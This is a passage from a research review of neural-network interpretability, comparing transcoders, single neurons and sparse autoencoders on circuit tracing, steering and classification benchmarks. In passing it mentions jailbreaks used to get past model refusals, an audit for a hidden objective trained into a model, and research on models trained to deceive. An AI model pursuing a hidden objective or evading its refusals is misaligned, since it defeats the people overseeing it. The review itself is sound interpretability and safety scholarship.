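| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 11,500 |

The last two columns divide up the latents found in both runs. In all but the largest transcoder, most of these latents match a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that wider transcoders discover few new stable latents, because only 22,000 out of a million are stable, and that number is close to the layer's 20,480 neuron poles.

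However, transcoders may also learn stable latents that are not neurons. The number of repeatable latents that match no neuron (last column) grew fivefold, and in the largest transcoder they were the majority. Some may be near-copies of neurons that just missed the cut-off, and others may be real combinations that a smaller dictionary has no room for. The researchers also found a substantial number of repeatable, unmatched latents in JumpReLU transcoders, but did not investigate what they were.

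The number of matched latents also depends on how training starts. In one type of transcoder, unmatched latents stayed fairly close to their random starting directions (median similarity 0.48), while matched latents moved completely away from theirs. When the researchers started the encoder at neuron directions instead, the share of latents with a similarity above 0.5 to a neuron rose from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss sooner. A dictionary made mostly of neuron directions therefore does about as well on the training objective as one made mostly of other directions, which weakens any claim that training found the right units, whichever kind it ends up with.

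None of this applies directly to SAEs on the residual stream, which include the best-known ones for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. A transcoder imitates one MLP, so copying that MLP's neurons is an obvious solution. Attention and neurons in several layers may contribute to a feature in the residual stream, so researchers may still need learned directions to describe it.

### What the neurons miss

Transcoders have a clear advantage over neurons in detecting specific two-word phrases. For each of 1,500 such phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski found the latent and the neuron that best detected it, then looked at the text that activated each unit most strongly. That text contained the right phrase for 75.6% of the latents and almost none of the neurons.

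The neurons did carry information about the phrases. Given one text with a phrase and one without, the best neuron for that phrase was more active on the text containing it 98.8% of the time, on average. But these neurons were even more active on something else, as Gurnee and colleagues had found with "social security". A model that divides its MLPs into many experts, and so has many more neurons, did better, with a matching neuron for 20.1% of phrases. We would expect this if neurons miss rare features partly because there are too few neurons. It is less clear that the model computes with each phrase as a unit, since a latent can describe the input accurately without corresponding to anything that later layers use.

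In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, matched latents accounted for almost none of the activity in the first layers and became common only about halfway through. In circuits, they made up at least 40% of the late-layer latents for nearly every transcoder, but at most a third of those in early layers. Early neurons may be more polysemantic, which would make them less useful for a transcoder to copy. Conclusions from layer 22 of a 34-layer model may therefore not apply to the layers that first combine letters and words.

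Neurons also look better at high activations than at low ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how easily a judge can tell one unit's examples from another's. Neurons and latents scored about the same on their strongest examples, but neurons did noticeably worse when the examples came from the whole range of activation. This fits the audits of what neurons mean, most of which focused on strong activations.

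The researchers tested whether weak activations matter by setting all but the most active neurons at each token to zero. The resulting output approximated the original MLP output less well than always predicting the average output. After they trained a single matrix to correct this output, the model's next-token predictions were closer to the original model's than when a transcoder replaced the MLP, although the transcoder still reconstructed the MLP output better.

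This suggests that some of what a transcoder reconstructs makes little difference to the model's behaviour. But the correction matrix had an advantage, because its training directly rewarded predictions close to the original model's, while standard transcoder training rewards only accurate reconstruction. A transcoder with the same correction might perform as well.

Latents can also be easier to understand than the neurons they are made from. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it activates three neurons in layer 22 that each respond to several things. The transcoder combines two to four neurons at a time and has latents that respond only to red. In text where such a latent is active, the examples for one of the neurons form a clear group, separate from the neuron's other meanings. Shabalin and Piotrowski consider this preliminary because it covers a single word, but researchers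 invented dictionaries for this kind of case.

### Neurons that add

For some well-studied behaviours, latents seem to add little beyond single neurons. Gurnee and colleagues described latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku that track position in a line of text. Shabalin and Piotrowski later found eight such latents in layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, and seven of them responded to position in almost the same way as a single neuron.

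Arithmetic is the most detailed example. The 28 neurons to which Feucht and colleagues traced addition, both in sums and in questions about dates and times, are in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers did not start by looking for readable neurons. For each task, they first trained a projection to find a small subspace of the residual stream that carries the answer, such that copying this part of the activations from one prompt to another also transfers the answer. They then measured how much of each neuron's output falls in that subspace:

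*ω* = |*R*ᵀ*w*| ÷ |*w*|,

where *w* is the neuron's output direction and the columns of *R* are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace. For addition, the subspace had 16 dimensions, and a random direction would have an *ω* of about 0.06. Only 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons scored above 0.4. The neurons that the researchers found for months, weekdays and hours were, with one exception, among these 28.

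Setting the 28 neurons to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Setting all the others in the layer to zero reduced it only to 86%. Most of those extra mistakes occurred when both numbers were large, so the threshold probably excluded a few neurons that help with larger sums.

Many of these neurons would look polysemantic to someone who only read a list of examples. One responds to both 06:00 and 16:00 because it tracks the last digit. Another has two inputs, one active when the starting hour is a multiple of five and the other when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of five. The gated MLP multiplies these inputs, so the neuron responds when both conditions hold. Two other neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. When Feucht and colleagues removed them, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers, such as the month before or after the correct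 one.

Neurons that track the same remainder, such as the remainder after division by ten, each add a vector to the same plane, and the angle of the combined vector gives the answer. No single neuron represents the sum. Looking at neurons helps explain how the model adds, but the result is easier to read from the planes.

Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the same mechanism in three transcoders. Most of the latents that wrote to the subspace for sums were copies of the 28 neurons, and only these copies had strong effects. Removing their contributions reduced accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. Here the transcoders recovered the neurons but found no better units. But arithmetic may be unusually favourable to neurons, because it demands exact answers and researchers know in advance which quantities to look for.

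### Groups of neurons that recur

Studies of agreement or arithmetic begin with a task the researcher has chosen. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, instead searched ten million ordinary prompts for groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that repeatedly matter together, then examined what each group does. The work comes from Goodfire, where Cammarata also works.

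For each prompt, they estimated every neuron's effect on the predicted next token by multiplying its activation by the gradient, and kept the top five neurons in each layer. They linked neurons that appeared together much more often than chance, and used an algorithm to divide the linked neurons into "communities" of at most 128. They then tested each community on new prompts, in some or all of the layers it spans, and passed those that met three conditions.

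1. Removing the community changes the model's prediction substantially.
2. Removing almost all the other MLP neurons in those layers changes the prediction very little.
3. Removing almost all the MLP neurons in those layers, including the community, changes the prediction substantially.

The third condition excludes trivial successes, since any group of neurons would seem enough to replace a layer's MLP if that MLP has no effect on the prompt. Under the second and third conditions, a few neurons that matter on a large share of prompts stay in place.

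The clearest community has six neurons in six layers and, after "an", promotes words that begin with a vowel. Shilov and colleagues tested it on 8,000 prompts ending in "an" and measured how much the model's predictions changed using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of next-token probabilities are identical. Removing the six neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99. For example, the model's continuation of "Diagnostic services play an" changed from "essential" to "crucial". Removing all 86,016 neurons in the six layers except these six and four of the generally important ones gave a median of 0.053.

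The six neurons are mostly redundant. On prompts where the community passed the tests, removing any one of them made almost no difference, and one neuron in layer 14 could produce most of the community's effect alone. A researcher who ablated the neurons one at a time would have concluded that none of them matters. Other communities are less redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron severely disrupted the prediction.

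Overall, at least one community passed the tests on 10.3% of new prompts. A passing community is only a partial explanation, because it may cover the MLP in a single layer while attention and all the other layers run as usual. On 3.3% of prompts, one community accounted for at least 12 layers.

Some successes will be due to chance, because there are thousands of communities and many combinations of layers to try. In a smaller run with one million prompts, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between communities while keeping each community's size and layers the same. The shuffled communities covered 2.9% of prompts and the real ones 9.9%. The real communities therefore clearly capture something, but the shuffled communities succeed too often to ignore chance.

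Most of what the communities capture is also fairly simple. According to a language model's classification, communities that complete common phrases accounted for 31% of the covered prompts, and those that suppress particular words for another 20%. Retrieval and calculation together accounted for 3%. The method examines only the last token of each prompt, so it would miss neurons that process the numbers in "2+5=" before the model reaches the equals sign. The unexplained prompts may therefore involve larger groups of neurons, work done at earlier tokens, or groups that the algorithm failed to find. Shilov and colleagues did not run the same search with latents, so the 10.3% is not evidence that neurons do better.

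### The same task, different neurons

A circuit that works on average may still describe few individual examples well. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested this on five models and six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of units with the largest estimated effects. They defined the task's circuit as the units selected in at least half of the examples.

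Consistency is the share of an example's units that belong to the task's circuit. Specificity is measured by comparing the accuracy loss on a task after ablating its own circuit with the average accuracy loss after ablating the other tasks' circuits. The ranges in the table cover two methods of estimating effects, one of which is RelP.

| Units | Share of an example's units in the task's circuit (median) | Extra accuracy lost from ablating the task's own circuit |
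|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 78–89% | 1–5 percentage points |
| Neurons | about 4% | 27–29 percentage points |

Circuits made of large parts overlapped heavily between tasks, and ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own, so we can learn little from these circuits about any one task. Neuron circuits were specific to their task but varied greatly between examples.

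The low consistency is compatible with the finding of a short list of agreement neurons. Ten per cent of a model's neurons is about 23,000 to 35,000, more than a hundred times the size of the agreement circuit. If 4% of them recur, the common core is around a thousand neurons, and removing the core usually damaged the task. The other 96% may include many neurons with tiny effects that happened to rank high on one example. Such neurons can't fully explain the low consistency, because neurons remained much less consistent than larger parts when Li and Subramani used smaller circuits. The agreement sentences also came from a few templates, which probably made the same neurons matter each time.

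The size and membership of a neuron circuit also depend partly on the method used to find it. For the same task and model, the neuron circuits from the two methods had an average overlap of only 0.16, measured as the number of neurons in both circuits divided by the number in either. Arora and colleagues had likewise needed a new method before neurons matched latents.

When Li and Subramani repeated the experiment with SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B, the circuits were only slightly more consistent than those made of neurons, and about equally specific. Ablating a task's own circuit removed an extra 28.3% of the original accuracy for latents and 29.7% for neurons. These results are from one small model, but the variation between examples does not seem to come from using neurons as the units.

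## Do sparse autoencoder features help with practical tasks?

Nobody has a list of a model's own features, so it is hard to check latents against them. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a more practical test. They reasoned that if SAEs will eventually help with ambitious goals, such as finding out whether a model is deceiving people, they should already let researchers do something better than other methods can.

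Performance on practical tasks is only indirect evidence about whether a dictionary contains the features a model uses. A dictionary could contain exactly those features and still perform worse than a simpler method. Suppose the human concept of a harmful request corresponds to a mixture of 30 of the model's features. A classifier restricted to five latents would do worse than one that can use every activation, even if all five latents matched features the model uses. A dictionary can also be useful without containing the model's features. For example, one of the random dictionaries that Korznikov and colleagues tested matched a trained SAE at predicting concepts.

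Most practical tests also compare latents with prompting or with classifiers trained on labelled data, so they provide little evidence on whether neurons would do better than latents. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) cites one exception, a 2024 study by Chaudhary and Geiger in which latents were worse than neurons at separating geographical facts.

### Steering and detection in AxBench

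Steering means pushing a model's output towards a concept, for example by adding a direction to its activations while it generates text. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other methods for steering towards concepts and detecting them, at two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models. The 500 concepts per layer came from the public labels of SAE latents, so each concept supposedly had a latent that represented it. The methods that needed training received 144 examples per concept, half of which contained the concept. The detection tests also included texts that used a related word in a different sense.

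To test steering, they gave the models everyday instructions and had a language model give each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero. For example, ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give an overall score of 1.2. To test detection, they used the AUC, which is the probability that a method gives a higher score to a random text with the concept than to a random text without it.

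| Method | Detection (guessing = 0.5) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
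| SAE latent that best fits the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

Much of the SAEs' poor detection score comes from the labels. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to pick a latent, instead of relying on its label, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They acknowledge that automatic labels often describe single tokens and miss more abstract meanings. But these latents still scored only slightly higher than a classifier that counts words and doesn't use the model's internals.

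Picking latents this way did not improve steering, so good detectors aren't necessarily good at changing the output. The linear probe is a clearer example, since it was among the best methods for detection but worse than the SAEs at steering. This would be expected if the best direction for detecting a property differs from the direction that produces it, as in the example of cats and cars. ReFT-r1 also uses one direction per concept and scored more than three times as high on steering, so the weak steering is not a limit of single directions in general.

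### A reply that chose its latents differently

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underrated SAEs. They labelled latents using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and checked how well a cut-off on that share predicted each tag. They dropped rare tags and latents that seemed to have little effect on the output, and tested the 50 best matches. They also used sparser SAEs than AxBench had, but this made little difference.

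With tags from several of the forums, latents steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen did not manage to steer Llama 3.1 8B well. They also did not run LoRA on the new concepts, which weakens that comparison. Prompting scored higher on these concepts than on AxBench's, which suggests that the new concepts are easier.

Jørgensen and Hansen also choose a separate steering strength for each latent and present this as an improvement on AxBench, which they say used one strength for all latents. But Wu and colleagues write in AxBench that they chose the strength separately for each concept. Jørgensen and Hansen did search more finely, with 20 strengths and 20 instructions per latent, compared with 14 and 10 in AxBench.

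The more important change is in the choice of latents. AxBench tested whether someone who wants a particular concept can steer with the latent labelled for it. Jørgensen and Hansen tested whether some latents steer well, and found that some do. They matched latents to tags by when the latents were active, yet steering with those latents usually pushed the output towards the tagged topic, even when they skipped the filter for effects on the output. This is good evidence that well-chosen latents can have the causal effects their labels suggest.

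The examples also show why such a latent may have little practical use. With the "alcohol" latent turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly. With the "China" latent turned up, it answered a question about what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, by recommending Beijing. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as controlled damage to the model and see its value mainly in research.

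### Classifiers with scarce or unreliable data

Kantamneni and colleagues looked for conditions in which latents might work better than raw activations as inputs to a classifier. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or the names of basketball players, and trained classifiers on Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token of each text. Latents that already correspond to concepts might help when examples are few or labels are wrong, whereas a classifier with plenty of good data can learn what it needs from the raw activations.

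If researchers try enough methods on enough tasks, some will win by luck. To account for this, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the method that did best on validation data for each task, then measured its performance on separate test data. They did this first with five standard methods that use the raw activations, and then with classifiers built on 16 or 128 latents added to the options. With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, they picked a latent-based classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance was slightly worse than with the standard methods alone. Adding latents also brought no average gain with as few as two training examples, or when one class made up only 5% of the data.

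When some labels were wrong, logistic regression on sparse autoencoder latents had no meaningful advantage over logistic regression on the raw activations at any level of corruption, up to half the labels. The comparison used logistic regression for both because corrupted validation data can't identify the better method.

Latents often did worse when the test data differed from the training data, although this comparison covered only eight tasks. In one of them, a single latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. Its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations of the texts because it was not active on the French phrase at all. Someone who knew it only as the "living room" latent would not have expected it to miss the French phrase.

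Bricken and others at Anthropic had earlier found that latents were slightly better than raw activations at detecting misuse related to biology. They took the highest activation of each latent across the text, and did the same with each coordinate of the raw activations. That is a poor way to treat raw activations, because the coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the comparison on 60 tasks. Latents pooled in this way beat a classifier on the last token's activations in 19.6% of tasks, but in only 8.7% when the competing classifier could learn which tokens to focus on. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that, throughout the project, promising results for SAEs disappeared once the researchers found a strong enough baseline.

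### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues studied one task in more depth by training classifiers to recognise requests for harmful help. Some of these requests included jailbreaks, wordings designed to get past a model's refusals. They tested the classifiers on requests from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were absent from the training data. They expected a classifier that used only a few latents to ignore accidental patterns in the training data and so do better on the new requests.

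An ordinary linear probe generalised better to the new requests, with an AUC of 0.999. The best single latent did not fit the training data well. Classifiers with about 20 latents did, but they performed noticeably worse on the new requests. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half of the gap with the linear probe.

Part of the problem was that the SAE had lost information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's full reconstruction instead of the original activations, the probe's AUC fell by less than 0.002 on familiar requests but by almost 0.05 on new ones. The lost information therefore seems to matter most on new requests, where a detector needs to be reliable.

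Latents did help the researchers find a fault in their data. A latent that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless requests, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers corrected this before the final comparison, and the correction probably helped the linear probe too. The results may therefore understate how useful the SAEs were to the project.

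In an earlier progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described scaling SAEs to larger models and studying their basic properties as its two main goals. After the harmful-request experiments, the team gave this research lower priority. Smith and colleagues based the decision on their own results as well as AxBench, Kantamneni and colleagues' tests, a failed attempt to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, and known faults such as absorption. They expected SAEs to remain useful in some situations but thought the field had probably invested too much in them.

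### What a lost benchmark says about latents

Sam Marks, who had helped develop SHIFT, objected that the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, and so were not a fair test of whether SAEs decompose activations correctly. Even with a perfect dictionary, he argued, such classifiers might not generalise better to new data.

This objection is persuasive for classification. A linear probe can use any direction in the activations and is trained on examples of the exact distinction it has to make. An SAE learns its latents without training on the task, and it loses some of the information in the activations. Smith and colleagues came to a similar view and were no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on new data. The size of the gap still counts against SAEs, because a researcher who wants to monitor a model for harmful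 requests needs a good detector for them, whether or not the model treats them as a single category.

Marks thinks a fairer test is to have people decide which latents a classifier may use, as they do in SHIFT. But he acknowledges that SHIFT's original task was easier than he had thought. The task was to stop a classifier that predicts people's professions from relying on their gender, and deleting gendered words from the text also works well. This weakens SHIFT as evidence that latents are useful. They might still be necessary for a property that does not show up in a few obvious words, but someone would have to demonstrate that on a harder task.

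SAEs have also had a few successes with known concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues describe work by Karvonen and colleagues, who found that when labelled data was scarce, removing latents was better than other methods at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a compact notation for text patterns). Smith and colleagues consider such cases somewhat niche, because a regular expression is the kind of simple concept that an SAE is likely to capture.

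### Finding concepts nobody specified

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the negative results come from tasks such as steering and detection, where the researcher names a concept in advance and many other good methods are available. They argue that SAEs are more useful when the researcher doesn't know which concepts matter, because SAEs provide a long list of candidates to search.

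Their main example is a method for generating hypotheses about text, which Movva and others had published earlier.

1. Convert each document into a list of numbers with a language model, and use an SAE to turn that list into a few active latents.
2. Use a statistical model to select the latents that best predict an outcome, such as how many readers click on a headline.
3. Have a language model compare documents that strongly activate each selected latent with documents that don't, and describe the difference as a hypothesis.

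*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports two of the results: headlines that mention surprise or shock attracted more engagement, and reviews that mention food safety were associated with lower restaurant ratings. According to Peng and colleagues, the method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic models or counts of short phrases, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. It also did better than selecting directly from the numbers that represent each document. The position paper gives no figures for these comparisons. Movva is an author of both papers.

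Errors in the latents matter less for generating hypotheses than for detection. If a latent for surprise misses a third of the surprising headlines, researchers can still use it to form a hypothesis about surprise, then test that hypothesis by labelling the headlines directly, without the SAE. This test protects against false hypotheses, but if the dictionary has no latent for an important concept, the results will not reveal the gap.

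The method is therefore useful even if its latents are not units of any model's computation. The aim is to learn about headlines or restaurant reviews, and for that the dictionary only has to divide the text in a convenient way. Another participant in the discussion with Marks compares SAEs to clustering algorithms, which can reveal patterns in data without finding a single correct set of categories.

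Peng and colleagues' second example is about models themselves. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that wrote a couplet with "grab it" at the end of the first line and "rabbit" at the end of the second. Latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before the model began the second line. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and experiments that changed the activations supported this. Few researchers would have thought to train a probe for "rabbit" at the end of the first line. The study used transcoders, which Peng and colleagues count as a kind of SAE, so it is better evidence for learned dictionaries in general than for standard SAEs.

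*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses latents in a similar way to compare models' responses. It finds, for instance, that Grok-4 asks users for more context much more often than GPT-5. Peng and colleagues describe another study that looked for patterns in the human ratings used to train language models. It found that raters often preferred toxic responses and tended to reject ones that emphasised environmental sustainability.

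Researchers can sometimes make the same discoveries with other methods. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that responded to ungrammatical sentences, but its predictions often differed from the labels in a standard grammar dataset. Many of the labels turned out to be wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent was much more accurate than logistic regression, which had been trained on the wrong labels. But the errors could also be found by checking the sentences where logistic regression's predictions differed from the labels. Similarly, in a dataset of human and AI-written text, both methods revealed that the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop.

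The same problem came up in an audit at Anthropic, where teams looked for a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. SAEs were one of the tools, but Marks reports that searching the training data by meaning also worked well. He takes this as a sign that auditors need interpretability less often than he had thought. An SAE still has an advantage when a dataset contains several hidden patterns, because its dictionary of features can separate many directions, whereas a single probe finds only one. The dictionary is also quick to search once it has been built.

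The distinction between known and unknown concepts fits the evidence reasonably well, but Peng and colleagues drew it after seeing most of the results. They don't claim it is absolute, and they expect SAEs to become more competitive on known concepts. A stronger test would be to give two groups of researchers the same unexplained behaviour and the same amount of time, provide only one group with a dictionary, and count the correct explanations each group finds.

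### How much researchers still use SAEs

Google DeepMind's team said it would turn to comparing models, studying models trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length. Goodfire had closed its SAE interface and API by February 2026, and later that year it published several of the studies that favour neurons. Anthropic's 2026 study of line breaks used a crosscoder instead of a standard SAE.

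SAEs remain common outside this kind of research. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses latents to find wording typical of AI-written text and builds classifiers that people can inspect. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents a tool for examining how a classifier sorts documents. Its example dictionary has 6,144 latents, of which eight are active per token. Social scientists have also adopted SAEs. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) combines them with formal tests of many hypotheses at once, and *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adapts the method to account for factors the researcher already knows about.

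Researchers now combine SAEs with other methods. *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026), for example, first identifies a direction for political partisanship in a language model's activations on tweets, then uses an SAE to break the signal into parts that people can describe. At layer 18, a dictionary with 64 active latents captured most, but not all, of what a probe on the raw activations could detect, so the probe remains the better detector.

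Work on steering with SAEs has also continued, with *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) appearing in November. Researchers are still releasing new dictionaries, including the public transcoders for Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 that Shabalin and Piotrowski compared with neurons.

SAEs are therefore now the dominant method only for some tasks. They are still the standard way to get a readable list of candidate concepts from activations when researchers don't know what to look for. A linear probe is usually more accurate for detecting a known concept and needs less compute, and prompting and fine-tuning work better for controlling what a model writes. Transcoders have largely replaced standard SAEs for tracing how a model computes an answer, and neurons are now a serious alternative to both.
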